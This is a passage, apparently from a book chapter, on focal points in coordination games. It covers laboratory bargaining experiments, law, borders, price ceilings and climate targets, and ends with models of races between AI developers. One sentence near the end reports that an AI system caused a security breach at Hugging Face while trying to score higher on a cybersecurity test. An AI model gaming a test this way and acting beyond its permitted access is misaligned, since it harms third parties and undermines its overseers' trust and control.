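Team reasoning predicts that players will ignore a ten-cent difference, because both do far better by choosing X than by failing to match. Crawford and his co-authors instead explained the failures with level-k reasoning. They assumed that a level-0 player is slightly more likely than not to choose the label that pays them more, and that higher pay influences this player more than salience does.

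Suppose that probability is 0.52. A level-1 Player 1 then expects Player 2 to choose X with probability 0.52 and Y with probability 0.48.

1. When the larger prize is $5.10, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to Player 1 and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45. Player 1 chooses X, the label that favours Player 2.
2. Player 2 reasons in the same way about Player 1 and chooses Y. Each has given way to the other, so they miss.
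3. When the larger prize is $6, Y is worth 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 to Player 1, so Player 1 now chooses Y. Player 2 chooses X, and they miss again because both have held out.

Level-2 players expect a level-1 partner, so when payoffs differ they choose the opposite of what a level-1 player in the same role would choose. If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, which is close to earlier estimates, then 70 per cent of Player 1s and 30 per cent of Player 2s should choose X when the difference is ten cents. The actual figures were 78 and 28 per cent. At larger differences the predictions swap, and 33 to 36 per cent of Player 1s and about 60 per cent of Player 2s chose X. When payoffs are equal, players have only the label to guide them, so everybody at level 1 or 2 should choose X.

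This explains why a tiny difference can matter so much. The ten cents hardly change what a match is worth, but they change what each player expects the other to do, so players start their reasoning from the difference in payoffs instead of the label.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the account works only if the level-0 probability lies between 5.1/10.1 = 0.505 and 6/11 = 0.545, a range the economists found by looking at the results they wanted to explain. The skyscraper answers also don't show the switch from giving way to holding out. At a difference of $1, around 60 per cent of people in both roles chose the Sears Tower. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a later survey of such models, concludes that a full account of these games will include some level-k reasoning, but that this is "far from the end of the story".

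Another experiment found evidence for both team reasoning and level-k reasoning. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden gave players three options without salient labels. One paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, and another reversed those amounts. The third was the odd one out, so team reasoners should have chosen it. When it paid 9 and 8, only 5.6 per cent did. When it paid 9 and 9, 69 per cent chose it, although under the level-k model nobody above level 0 should. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) discuss these results in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* and conclude that treating labels as mere tie-breakers is too extreme. They also cite a study that found more level-k reasoning when players' interests conflicted and more team reasoning when their interests aligned.

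### Discs on a bargaining table

Crawford's players had to name the same thing, but people who are bargaining usually claim different things, such as separate pieces of land. In 2013 Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui designed a game around such claims, adapting the diagrams of squares and circles from 1994. Two players have bases on opposite sides of a nine-by-nine grid, and discs worth money lie between them. Each player separately claims any discs they want. If both claim the same disc, neither player gets anything. Otherwise, each keeps what they claimed.

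In one example, a table has two discs, one worth 6 near the left-hand base and one worth 5 near the right-hand base. A player who claims neither disc earns nothing, and one who claims both earns something only if the other claims neither. This leaves each player to choose between the near disc and the far one. The left-hand player chooses a row.

| | Near disc | Far disc |
|---|---|---|
| **Near disc** | 6, 5 | 0, 0 |
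| **Far disc** | 0, 0 | 5, 6 |

Distance plays no part in the rules, and swapping the discs would change only the names in the payoff table. Yet when the discs were worth 6 and 5, 76 per cent of left-hand players and 78 per cent of right-hand players claimed the disc nearer to them. Two players drawn at random would therefore have agreed 0.76 × 0.78 + 0.24 × 0.22 = 65 per cent of the time. In Crawford's game, with payoffs in the same proportion ($6 and $5), the figure was 46 per cent.

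For comparison, the experimenters also placed the discs at equal distances from both bases. These figures from Isoni and colleagues' survey are the shares of the available money that players could expect to receive.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Discs equally distant |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 84% | 47% |
| **6 and 5** | 65% | 49% |
| **8 and 3** | 51% | 46% |
| **10 and 1** | 37% | 35% |

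Closeness made a statistically significant difference at 6 and 5 and at 8 and 3, but not at 10 and 1. It also helped when there were four or eight discs, where players could claim cautiously by leaving the ones near the middle. A label can therefore influence a dispute, contrary to the simplest reading of Crawford's results. One plausible reason is that "near me" connects a disc with a person and so suggests who should have it, whereas X isn't connected with either player. The people and instructions also differed between the experiments, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

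### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Laboratory games may exaggerate conflict by telling both sides who will come out ahead. Real negotiators often know less, and Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues expected that hiding the payoffs would make people rely more on closeness. They gave each disc a separate value for each player, and told players either all the values, only their own, or only the two possible amounts, without matching them to discs.

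Suppose each player values one disc at £11 and the other at £10. Either player's £11 disc may be the near one or the far one, which gives four possible arrangements. In two of them the players prefer different discs, so both can have what they want, and in the other two they prefer the same disc. Players who see only their own values can't tell which case they are in. If both claim their near discs, they always agree, and they average £10.50 across the four arrangements. If both claim the disc they value more, they clash in half the arrangements and average £5.50. They should therefore ignore their own values and claim their near discs.

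Players found that hard to do. When they knew only what the discs were worth to themselves, they claimed the near disc less often than players who knew that their interests conflicted, and if anything agreed less often too. Closeness helped more when players had no information about which disc was worth more, but still less than when everyone knew the discs were equally valuable.

This looks inconsistent with the lottery experiments, in which pairs who knew least agreed most. The difference may be that ignorance ruled out a competing solution in the lottery experiments but doesn't at the bargaining table. A lottery player who didn't know the other prize couldn't work out the equal-money split, which left only an equal split of the tickets. A player at the bargaining table who doesn't know the other's values still knows which disc they would prefer, so they have another basis for choosing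 besides closeness.

### Talking beforehand

Schelling argued that labels should also matter when people can talk, because talks with a deadline end with a moment when each side must decide without hearing from the other again. Players in the lottery experiments did reach most of their agreements just before time ran out.

Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui tested the argument in 2014 by giving players 90 seconds to make and change their claims, with each player able to see the other's. Players rarely left a disc unclaimed, and they tended to choose the most equal of the divisions that used up all the money. Closeness to the discs mattered mainly when several divisions were equally good by those standards, and then it influenced who got the larger share. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes a game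 in which the player nearer the more valuable discs earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches. In many games both players claimed the most valuable disc until one backed down at the last second.

In an interview for that article, Sugden suggested that spheres of influence may have worked similarly when the United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. But the experiment involved only a few dollars, and fear of nuclear war could explain both decisions without a focal point.

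One-way communication has a much larger effect. Cooper and colleagues (1993, reported in Isoni and colleagues' survey) used a game in which matching paid one player 600 points and the other 200. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message about what they intended to do, the figure rose to 96 per cent. It was 62 per cent when there was no message but both players knew that one of them moved first, even though the second couldn't see the first's move. A last-minute proposal had a similar effect in Schelling's question about the five letters. Marking out one player seems to settle a conflict more reliably than marking out an option, but it does so in that player's favour.

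Some ways of distinguishing the players help only certain pairs to coordinate. In Swedish experiments, Holm (2000) found that both men and women were more likely to hold out for their favourite outcome when they knew they were playing a woman. This helped mixed pairs to coordinate but not pairs of women, since both would tend to hold out.

### How much conflict a label can bear

Unequal payoffs alone harm coordination less than a conflict over which outcome to choose. In 2020 Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two effects with what they called the pizza night game. A husband and wife must meet at one of two pizza restaurants. The wife will enjoy the meal more than the husband at either one, but neither of them prefers one restaurant to the other. Players agreed more often in this game, even when one got 17 and the other only 4, than in games where they wanted different outcomes. They still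 agreed less often than when payoffs were equal.

The appeal of equality can lead people to pass up an option that would make one of them better off at no cost to the other. Bett and colleagues (2016) let two players match on payoffs of 7 and 6 or on payoffs of 6 and 6, and 40 per cent of players in each role chose the equal payoffs. Two players drawn at random would have matched only 52 per cent of the time.

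Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the X and Y games with all payoffs divided by ten or multiplied by three. Larger sums led more people to choose X when the players' interests agreed, but not when they conflicted. Tripling every payoff triples what players lose by failing to agree, but also what a player gives up by conceding.

Deciding in groups helps people coordinate somewhat. In Sitzia and Zheng (2019), teams of two played some of the bargaining-table and X and Y games and chose the salient option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close. Governments and companies also decide in groups, but their members answer to other people and may find it harder to concede than two students in an experiment.

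A label is most likely to help people coordinate when their interests conflict if the side it disfavours gives up little, if it connects each side with a particular share, and if no equal split or other standard competes with it. The bargaining table experiment gives the best estimate of how much a label helps. With no conflict, having one disc near each player raised the share of the money they could expect to take home by 38 percentage points. The gain was 16 points when the disfavoured player had to accept 5 instead of 6, and 6 points when that player had to accept 3 instead of 8. With 1 instead of 10, the gain was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

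## Evidence from law, borders, prices and climate targets, from 1993

Researchers can move a disc or change a label in a laboratory experiment and see what happens, but they cannot do that with a treaty or a war. Each historical case has only one outcome, usually with more than one possible explanation, as with the long non-use of nuclear weapons. To find out whether focal points matter outside the laboratory, researchers need cases in which the theory could have turned out to be wrong.

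### The European internal market

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast applied the idea to the European Community in 1993. Its member governments all expected to gain from removing trade barriers between them. They would also deal with one another indefinitely, so they could punish cheating, and the folk theorem implies that many bargains could then have lasted. For example, they could have written common standards for every product, or kept their own standards and admitted any goods that met another member's. They disagreed about which bargain was best, but they needed to settle on one because they could not punish cheating without agreeing on what counted as cheating.

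*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) gives the example of a bay where people catch too many fish. The residents could limit the number of licences, the catch per person or the number of fishing days. Any of these might be better than doing nothing, but if half the residents limit their catch and the other half limit their days, each half will think the other is cheating.

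Garrett and Weingast argued that the European Court of Justice gave member governments a focal point in 1979. Germany had barred Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained less alcohol than German law required of fruit liqueurs. The Court ruled that a product lawfully on sale in one member state could generally be sold in the others. This principle, mutual recognition, became a foundation of the programme to complete the internal market by the end of 1992.

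But a focal point is easy to name after the fact. If the governments had chosen common standards instead, a scholar could have pointed out that the Community's founding treaty already provided for them. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden warned in 1994 that explanations based on salience can be mere rationalisations of whatever happened. Mutual recognition may instead have prevailed because it suited the most powerful members. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier-Aitsahalia argued in 1994 that the ruling mattered less than the European Commission's campaign to turn it into a policy, which prompted governments and interest groups to respond.

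One reply is to define the focal point by something researchers can observe before they know the outcome, and then to look at many cases, including some that lack this feature. For instance, an old provincial boundary is on the map before anybody negotiates a new border, and a price ceiling is law before any firm sets its price. Another is to return to the laboratory and imitate the real institution there.

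### Statements by third parties

A "no smoking" sign may work because smokers fear a fine or respect the law. McAdams proposed a further reason in 2000. If a smoker and a non-smoker both want to avoid a row and have seen the sign, each will expect the smoker to give way. Schelling had made a similar argument about a broken traffic light. If a bystander starts directing traffic, drivers will tend to obey, even though the bystander has no authority and cannot punish anyone, because a driver who sees the other car being waved through has good reason to stop.

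This is hard to test in the field because a law that draws attention to a behaviour usually also carries penalties and some moral authority. McAdams and Nadler (2005), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, therefore used an experiment that did not mention law. Students played the game below, known as hawk–dove or chicken, for real dollars.

| | Give way | Insist |
|---|---|---|
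| **Give way** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Insist** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each one player insists and the other gives way. If q is the probability that the other player insists, giving way is worth 1 − q on average and insisting is worth 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q. Giving way is therefore better when q is above 1/2. If a player thinks q is exactly 1/2, the two choices are worth the same, so even a small change in expectations can determine which one the player makes.

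The full procedure appears in the working version, McAdams and Nadler (2003). The 103 students came in groups of 10 to 14 and played about nine rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. In some groups, the experimenter spun a spinner before each round to select one of the two equilibria. In others, a student acting as leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters picked some leaders by lottery and others by their scores in a quiz about a recent election. They secretly told the leaders what to write, so every group saw the same sequence of recommendations. The students were free to ignore both the spinner and the leader.

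| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| **None** | 51% |
| **Spinner** | 65% |
| **Leader picked by lottery** | 74% |
| **Leader picked by quiz score** | 76% |

The first row counts choices that matched what the spinner would have recommended. If players were about equally likely to comply whichever choice the message gave them, both members of a pair followed the spinner about 42 per cent of the time and the quiz winner about 58 per cent, compared with 26 per cent without a message. The spinner, which everyone knew to be random, therefore produced about half the increase that the quiz winner did. Players followed the quiz winners significantly more often than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of leader could easily have been chance.

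The spinner had an advantage over the letters X and Y in the experiments on unequal payoffs, because it gave each player a recommended choice. The recommendation raised compliance about as much when it was to give way as when it was to insist. Players also came to think it fairer to follow the recommendation, rating their opponents' choices 5.3 out of 7 for fairness when they matched it and 4.5 when they didn't.

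Some students may have followed the message to please the experimenter, who had told them they could take it into account. Others may have chosen an option simply because it was on their minds. McAdams and Nadler thought it more likely that the message changed what players expected of each other, but they could not rule out the simpler explanation with their data.

Their 2008 study came closer to real law. They asked 361 people to imagine a dispute with Morgan, who had bought their stolen cat in good faith. Some read that the law was on Morgan's side, and others that no court had ever decided the question. All read that the police and courts would take no action. In one version, if both people insisted on having the cat, it would go to a distant shelter and might die, which was the worst outcome for each of them. In the other, if both insisted, it would go to a responsible new owner, and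 insisting was the better choice whatever Morgan did.

Respect for the law should make people give way in both versions, but a focal point can matter only in the first, where the cat was at risk. In that version, the share who insisted fell from 44 per cent without a law to 27 per cent with one. In the other, the share hardly changed, from 66 to 64 per cent. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the law had the same effect in both versions, a difference this large between them would still appear by chance about one time in eight. The dispute was also imaginary, and people who said they based their choice on what they deserved almost entirely ignored the law. A second experiment, in which 92 law students imagined negotiating a contract, also supported the theory.

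McAdams and Nadler expected law to work this way only where people know the rule and interpret it alike. An established custom may also draw people towards a different outcome. Nadler (2017) added that people respond to law as members of groups, so a rule that coordinates one community may have less influence in another.

### Borders

New states have to agree on a border, and their officials, soldiers and residents then have to recognise the same line. The political scientists Carter and Goemans argued in *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011) that states solve both problems by reusing old administrative frontiers. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, for example, the boundaries between its republics became international borders.

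Carter and Goemans collected data on the new international borders that resulted from secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. Negotiators could have separated ethnic groups or followed mountains and rivers that an army could defend, so the theory could easily have failed this test. Carter and Goemans found that new borders followed earlier administrative frontiers instead. States were also significantly less likely to dispute a border later if it followed such a frontier.

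The second finding is harder to interpret than the first. Neighbours on good terms may find it easier to accept an existing line, and their good relations could then explain both the choice of border and the peace that followed. Governments may also keep old boundaries because other states are readier to recognise them. Old boundaries have practical advantages too, since people have already built roads, markets and offices around them. *International trade and coordination* (Carter and Goemans, 2018) found that trade recovered faster across new borders that followed earlier boundaries than across those that did not, and attributed this to less disruption of existing economic networks. An old line may therefore keep the peace because it is useful as well as prominent, and comparing old lines with new ones cannot fully separate the two effects.

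Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet argue in *Endogenous Colonial Borders* that European governments drew Africa's borders less arbitrarily than many people think. They compared the borders with maps of precolonial states, and used treaties and diplomatic histories to establish how negotiators chose each one. The frontiers of earlier African states directly affected 62 per cent of the borders between pairs of colonies or countries. Major rivers and lakes also served as focal points, much as the river did for Schelling's imaginary commanders. But people had traded along these waters and built states around them for centuries, so here too it is hard to separate prominence from practical value.

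### Legal claims to territory

International law has few means of forcing a state to hand over land, so territorial disputes are a good place to look for its other effects. Huth, Croco and Appel (2011) studied disputes from 1945 to 2000 and argued that the law provides a focal point only if the relevant principles are unambiguous and clearly favour one side. If both governments have a respectable case, each can cite the law to support its own demand, as players in the lottery experiments cited equal tickets or equal money.

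This gives the theory a testable prediction, that disputes with a clear legal favourite should be easier to settle than disputes without one, although the law exists in both. Huth and colleagues found strong support for this. Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) later studied the terms of negotiated settlements in *Bringing Law to the Table*. They expected the state with the better legal claim to demand more and get it, and the evidence again supported them. As in the laboratory, a focal point made agreement easier but gave most of the benefit to one side.

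These results have at least two other possible explanations. A government with a weak case may concede because it expects to lose in an international court. Or its leaders may have decided to settle for other reasons and use the law as an excuse to voters at home. In both cases, legal clarity would be associated with settlement even if it did nothing to coordinate expectations.

Carter, Wellhausen and Huth (2019), in *International Law, Territorial Disputes, and Foreign Direct Investment*, studied investors, who lose money if they misjudge the risk of war. They argued that a clear legal advantage in a territorial dispute points towards peace, and that investors respond by putting more money into the countries involved even before a settlement. This suggests, contrary to the after-the-fact objection, that outsiders can recognise a legal focal point in advance, though it doesn't show which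 mechanism leads to peace.

### Price ceilings

A focal point helps the parties who coordinate on it, but it can sometimes harm everyone else. In the 1980s, many American states capped credit card interest rates to protect borrowers. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) asked whether these caps had instead helped banks keep their rates high.

Banks that want to avoid competing on price need to settle on a rate, but discussing it would be illegal. A legal ceiling gives them a number they all know. If each bank expects the others to charge the ceiling rate and to respond if undercut, it may do best to charge that rate too.

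Banks might instead have charged the maximum because they would have liked to charge more. Suppose the ceiling is 18 per cent. A bank that would otherwise charge 20 has to charge 18, which is not a sign of collusion. A bank that would charge 16 under normal competition, but charges 18, is probably colluding. Both banks look the same in a list of interest rates, so Knittel and Stango built a statistical model to distinguish them.

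According to the working-paper version of *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, most card issuers in the sample faced a ceiling, and well over half of these charged exactly the maximum rate. A statistically significant share of them did so even though the ceiling wasn't forcing their rates down. Such collusion was more likely in states where a few banks dominated the market, and less likely where the ceiling was higher or when demand was high. This is roughly what one would expect, since a few banks can watch each other more easily than many can, and strong demand makes undercutting more tempting.

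Knittel and Stango found that collusion at state ceilings was common in the early 1980s but harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as banks began to compete nationally. In 1978 the Supreme Court had allowed national banks to charge out-of-state customers the rates permitted in the bank's home state, so banks competing across state lines did not all share the ceiling in a customer's own state. The timing supports the focal point explanation, but the conclusion still depends on the model's estimate of what each bank would have charged without a ceiling.

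Laboratory markets have failed to reproduce the effect. *Collusion through price ceilings* reports an experiment designed to make it as likely as possible, after earlier experiments had found no sign of it. Sellers still colluded no more often with a ceiling than without one, and ordinary competitive theory predicted their prices fairly well. Real banks deal with the same rivals for years, which may give them more opportunity to learn to collude than a short experiment does. But the experiment shows that a conspicuous number isn't enough to create a cartel.

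Giberson, in *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, describes a study which found that prices at Canadian petrol stations were 1 to 1.2 cents a litre higher where governments had introduced price ceilings. The researchers proposed that the ceilings had become focal points but said they couldn't confirm collusion without data on individual firms. The study's title, *Retail Gasoline Price Ceilings and Regulatory Capture*, suggests another possibility, that the industry had influenced the regulation in its own favour.

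### The 2°C and 1.5°C limits

In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus observed that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate beyond anything in the past several hundred thousand years. European Union ministers adopted a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures in 1996. That limit entered the United Nations climate talks through the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which presented it as "the scientific view" (Barrett and Dannenberg 2013). Governments took it up again in Cancún a year later.

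Small island states, some of which could lose much of their land to rising seas, had campaigned for 1.5°C. In Cancún governments agreed to consider this stricter limit. In the Paris Agreement of 2015 they promised to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on climate, reported that many kinds of damage would be substantially worse at 2°C than at 1.5°C. Many governments and campaigners then began to treat 1.5°C as the main target.

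Both limits are simple figures on a continuous scale, and when negotiators wanted a limit stricter than 2°C, they moved to 1.5°C rather than 1.8°C or 1.7°C. This seems to fit Schelling's observation that bargainers retreat from one conspicuous position to the next. But it is only one case, and science and the interests of the island states can explain why the limit became stricter. At most, prominence helps to explain why negotiators stopped at 1.5°C.

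The limits have coordinated governments' statements more than their emissions. Global emissions kept growing after Copenhagen, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. A government can agree on a goal while giving up little, but a country that cuts emissions bears the expense itself while everyone benefits. Cutting emissions therefore looks like a prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, so a focal point can't help countries settle on a better one.

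### Known and uncertain danger thresholds

The economist Scott Barrett pointed out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of a catastrophe could change countries' incentives. He considers a threshold beyond which the damage is sudden and very large. If everyone knows where the threshold is, and the others have done almost enough to stay clear of it, each country would rather do its part than push the world past it. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in this case.

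A small example shows why it matters whether countries know the threshold. Ten countries each decide how many units of emissions to cut, at a cost of 1 per unit. If the total cut is below the threshold, a catastrophe follows and every country loses 40.

1. Suppose everyone knows that 100 units are enough. If the other nine countries cut 10 each, the tenth can pay 10 to avoid losing 40, so it does. It is an equilibrium for all ten to cut 10 units. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to cut anything, because a country acting alone would have to pay 100 to save itself 40. This is a coordination game, similar to the stag hunt.
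2. Now suppose the number of units needed could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. This is worth 0.01 × 40 = 0.40 to the country that pays for the unit, which is less than its cost of 1. It is worth 4 to the ten countries together, so they would all be better off if everyone cut 15 units and removed the risk. But each of them would save money by cutting less, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to cut anything. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again.
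3. If the range is only 90 to 110, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 2 to the country that pays. All ten cutting 11 units is then an equilibrium, and there is no risk left.

The result depends on the width of the range. If the range is W units wide, an extra unit is worth 40/W to the country that pays for it, which is more than the unit costs only when W is below 40. Uncertainty about the size of the damage is much less harmful. If the loss could be anything from 20 to 60, the average loss is still 40, and countries that care only about the average should behave as they did in the first case.

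Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this reasoning with groups of people playing for money. When players knew the threshold, cooperation to avoid catastrophe was "virtually assured", and it made little difference whether they knew how large the loss would be. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

Before paying anything, players could propose a total for the group and pledge their own contributions. When they knew the threshold, their proposals, pledges and payments roughly matched. When it was uncertain, they pledged less than their proposals required and paid less than they had pledged. Communication therefore helped players coordinate when the game already had a good equilibrium, but it couldn't create one.

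Knowing the threshold tells countries how much they must do in total, but not how to divide the work. In the example, the ten countries could divide the 100 units in many ways, and equal shares are an obvious focal point only because the countries are identical. Real countries differ in wealth, past emissions and how much they would suffer, so each can find a principle of division that favours it. The experiments therefore probably overstate how easily governments would cooperate, even if scientists could locate a threshold exactly.

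In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether there is a dividing line like the one at W = 40. Their theory predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide. The results strongly supported this prediction, and behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near the line. Better science might therefore make little difference for a long time, then a large one once it has narrowed the range enough.

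An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In related experiments, players contributed more when they feared an uncertain catastrophe than when damage simply grew with emissions, though often not enough to avoid it. Groups also did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

The 2°C limit isn't a known threshold of the kind these groups needed. Scientists have not found a point at 2°C where gradual damage turns into catastrophe, and a government that expects the world to reach 2.1°C has no reason to think its own last few tonnes of emissions will cause one. Governments can agree on a limit without agreeing on where the danger begins, but in these experiments players' beliefs about the danger determined whether they kept their promises.

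## Whether AI developers face a coordination game, from 2013

A limit on AI development could fail the way the 2°C limit did if each developer does better by exceeding it whatever its rivals do. A focal point can help only if developers would rather stay within the limit when their rivals do too. Since 2013, researchers have built models to work out which of these situations AI developers are in.

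### A race with no safe equilibrium

In an early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

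Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses, so it gains by undercutting the leader whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of at most Δ/e without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e drops to 0.4, it is 50 per cent. Both teams would prefer a safe race, but unless the lead is at least as large as e, the team behind would gain by cutting corners, so a safe race is not an equilibrium that a focal point could select.

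Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/3, so the average risk rises to 67 per cent.

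That result is about knowing who is ahead. The teams choose once and never find out whether a rival has kept a promise, so the result doesn't count against inspections that would let them check.

### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, asked what would make companies behave better in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). By cooperation they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on everything else. They were not sure that a race to the bottom would happen. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and drug companies hurry to market without abandoning safety, probably because regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive. Those pressures would be weaker if AI advanced too suddenly for them to take effect.

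Let a be a company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues conclude from this that five things make cooperation more attractive: more trust (higher p), larger shared gains (higher a), less harm from a rival's betrayal (higher b), a smaller gain from betraying the rival (lower c) and a worse result when everyone defects (lower d).

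A game between two developers can show the limits of each factor. Each developer can hold a line or cross it, and the payoffs are the same as in the generals' stag hunt.

| | Hold | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Cross** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

As before, holding is worthwhile if the probability that the rival holds is at least 2/3. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors holding lowers that threshold to 1/2, so the factors are interchangeable here.

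They stop being interchangeable if the reward for crossing alone rises from 3 to 5. Crossing then yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival crosses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold still gains a point by crossing. Reducing exposure doesn't make mutual restraint stable either. To make it stable, someone has to raise the payoff of 4 for mutual restraint or lower the payoff of 5 for crossing alone.

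Askell and colleagues can give trust a larger role because they define a collective action problem broadly, as one in which each side expects to do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. This definition includes a stag hunt between players who distrust each other. They note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

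One way to lower the 5 is to catch breaches. Suppose that when a developer crosses alone, its rival finds out in time with probability q and crosses too, leaving both with 2. The first developer's expected payoff is then 5(1 − q) + 2q = 5 − 3q, which is less than the 4 it gets when both hold if q is above 1/3. Catching breaches also raises the expected payoff of a developer that holds while its rival crosses, from 0 to 2q. Holding is the better choice if the developer thinks the probability that its rival will hold is above (2 − 2q)/(1 + q).

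| Chance of catching a breach in time | Confidence needed that the rival will hold |
|---|---|
| **33% or less** | No level is enough |
| **40%** | 86% |
| **50%** | 67% |
| **70%** | 35% |
| **90%** | 11% |

Above 33 per cent the game is a stag hunt again. Both sides crossing is still an equilibrium, because neither wants to hold back alone, so each developer still needs some reason to expect the other to hold back. The "in time" condition is hard to meet when a few months' lead may be worth a lot. One proposal for meeting it is to use embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company.

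### Which game the developers are in

Some heads of AI companies describe a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh open a paper with this exchange. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic later wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

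Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that planned to go ahead alone would also want its rivals to believe in a shared pause, just as both generals would promise peace. Actions that set a company back are better evidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at the software company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. An AI system had caused the breach while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. So a developer will sometimes pause without waiting for others, at least briefly, when it thinks the danger is close enough.

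*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, so they face a coordination game.

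Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. The outcome then depends on how much the firms trust each other. If they have little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they have a lot, two sensible firms almost never race forever. In between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and this is the range in which a focal point could help.

Better monitoring has mixed effects in this model. If firms are very slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. But if they learn sooner, each is tempted to let the other stop first and to follow only after confirming this. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, which returns only when detection becomes faster still.

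Stopping permanently is a demanding requirement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can instead change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced and 6 per cent if they kept pace with safety research, and the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead they get. Keeping pace is then better for both firms if that risk is more than about 4 per cent a year. If the risk is lower, they would choose to race even if they could sign a binding contract.

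Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on how far the two firms and safety research have progressed. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. A firm that has fallen behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on how far the leader has got. The leader can reduce it, and if the danger is great enough, it prefers to wait for safety research even though its rival will catch up. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can then gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

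The models leave out the harm to everyone else, which would strengthen the case for restraint if firms cared about it. They also can't show which range real developers fall in, because nobody has measured the risk. Developers also disagree about how large the risk is. A firm that thinks disaster is unlikely may expect a payoff of 5 from crossing alone, while its worried rival expects 3. In that case there is no equilibrium in which both hold, however worried the rival is.

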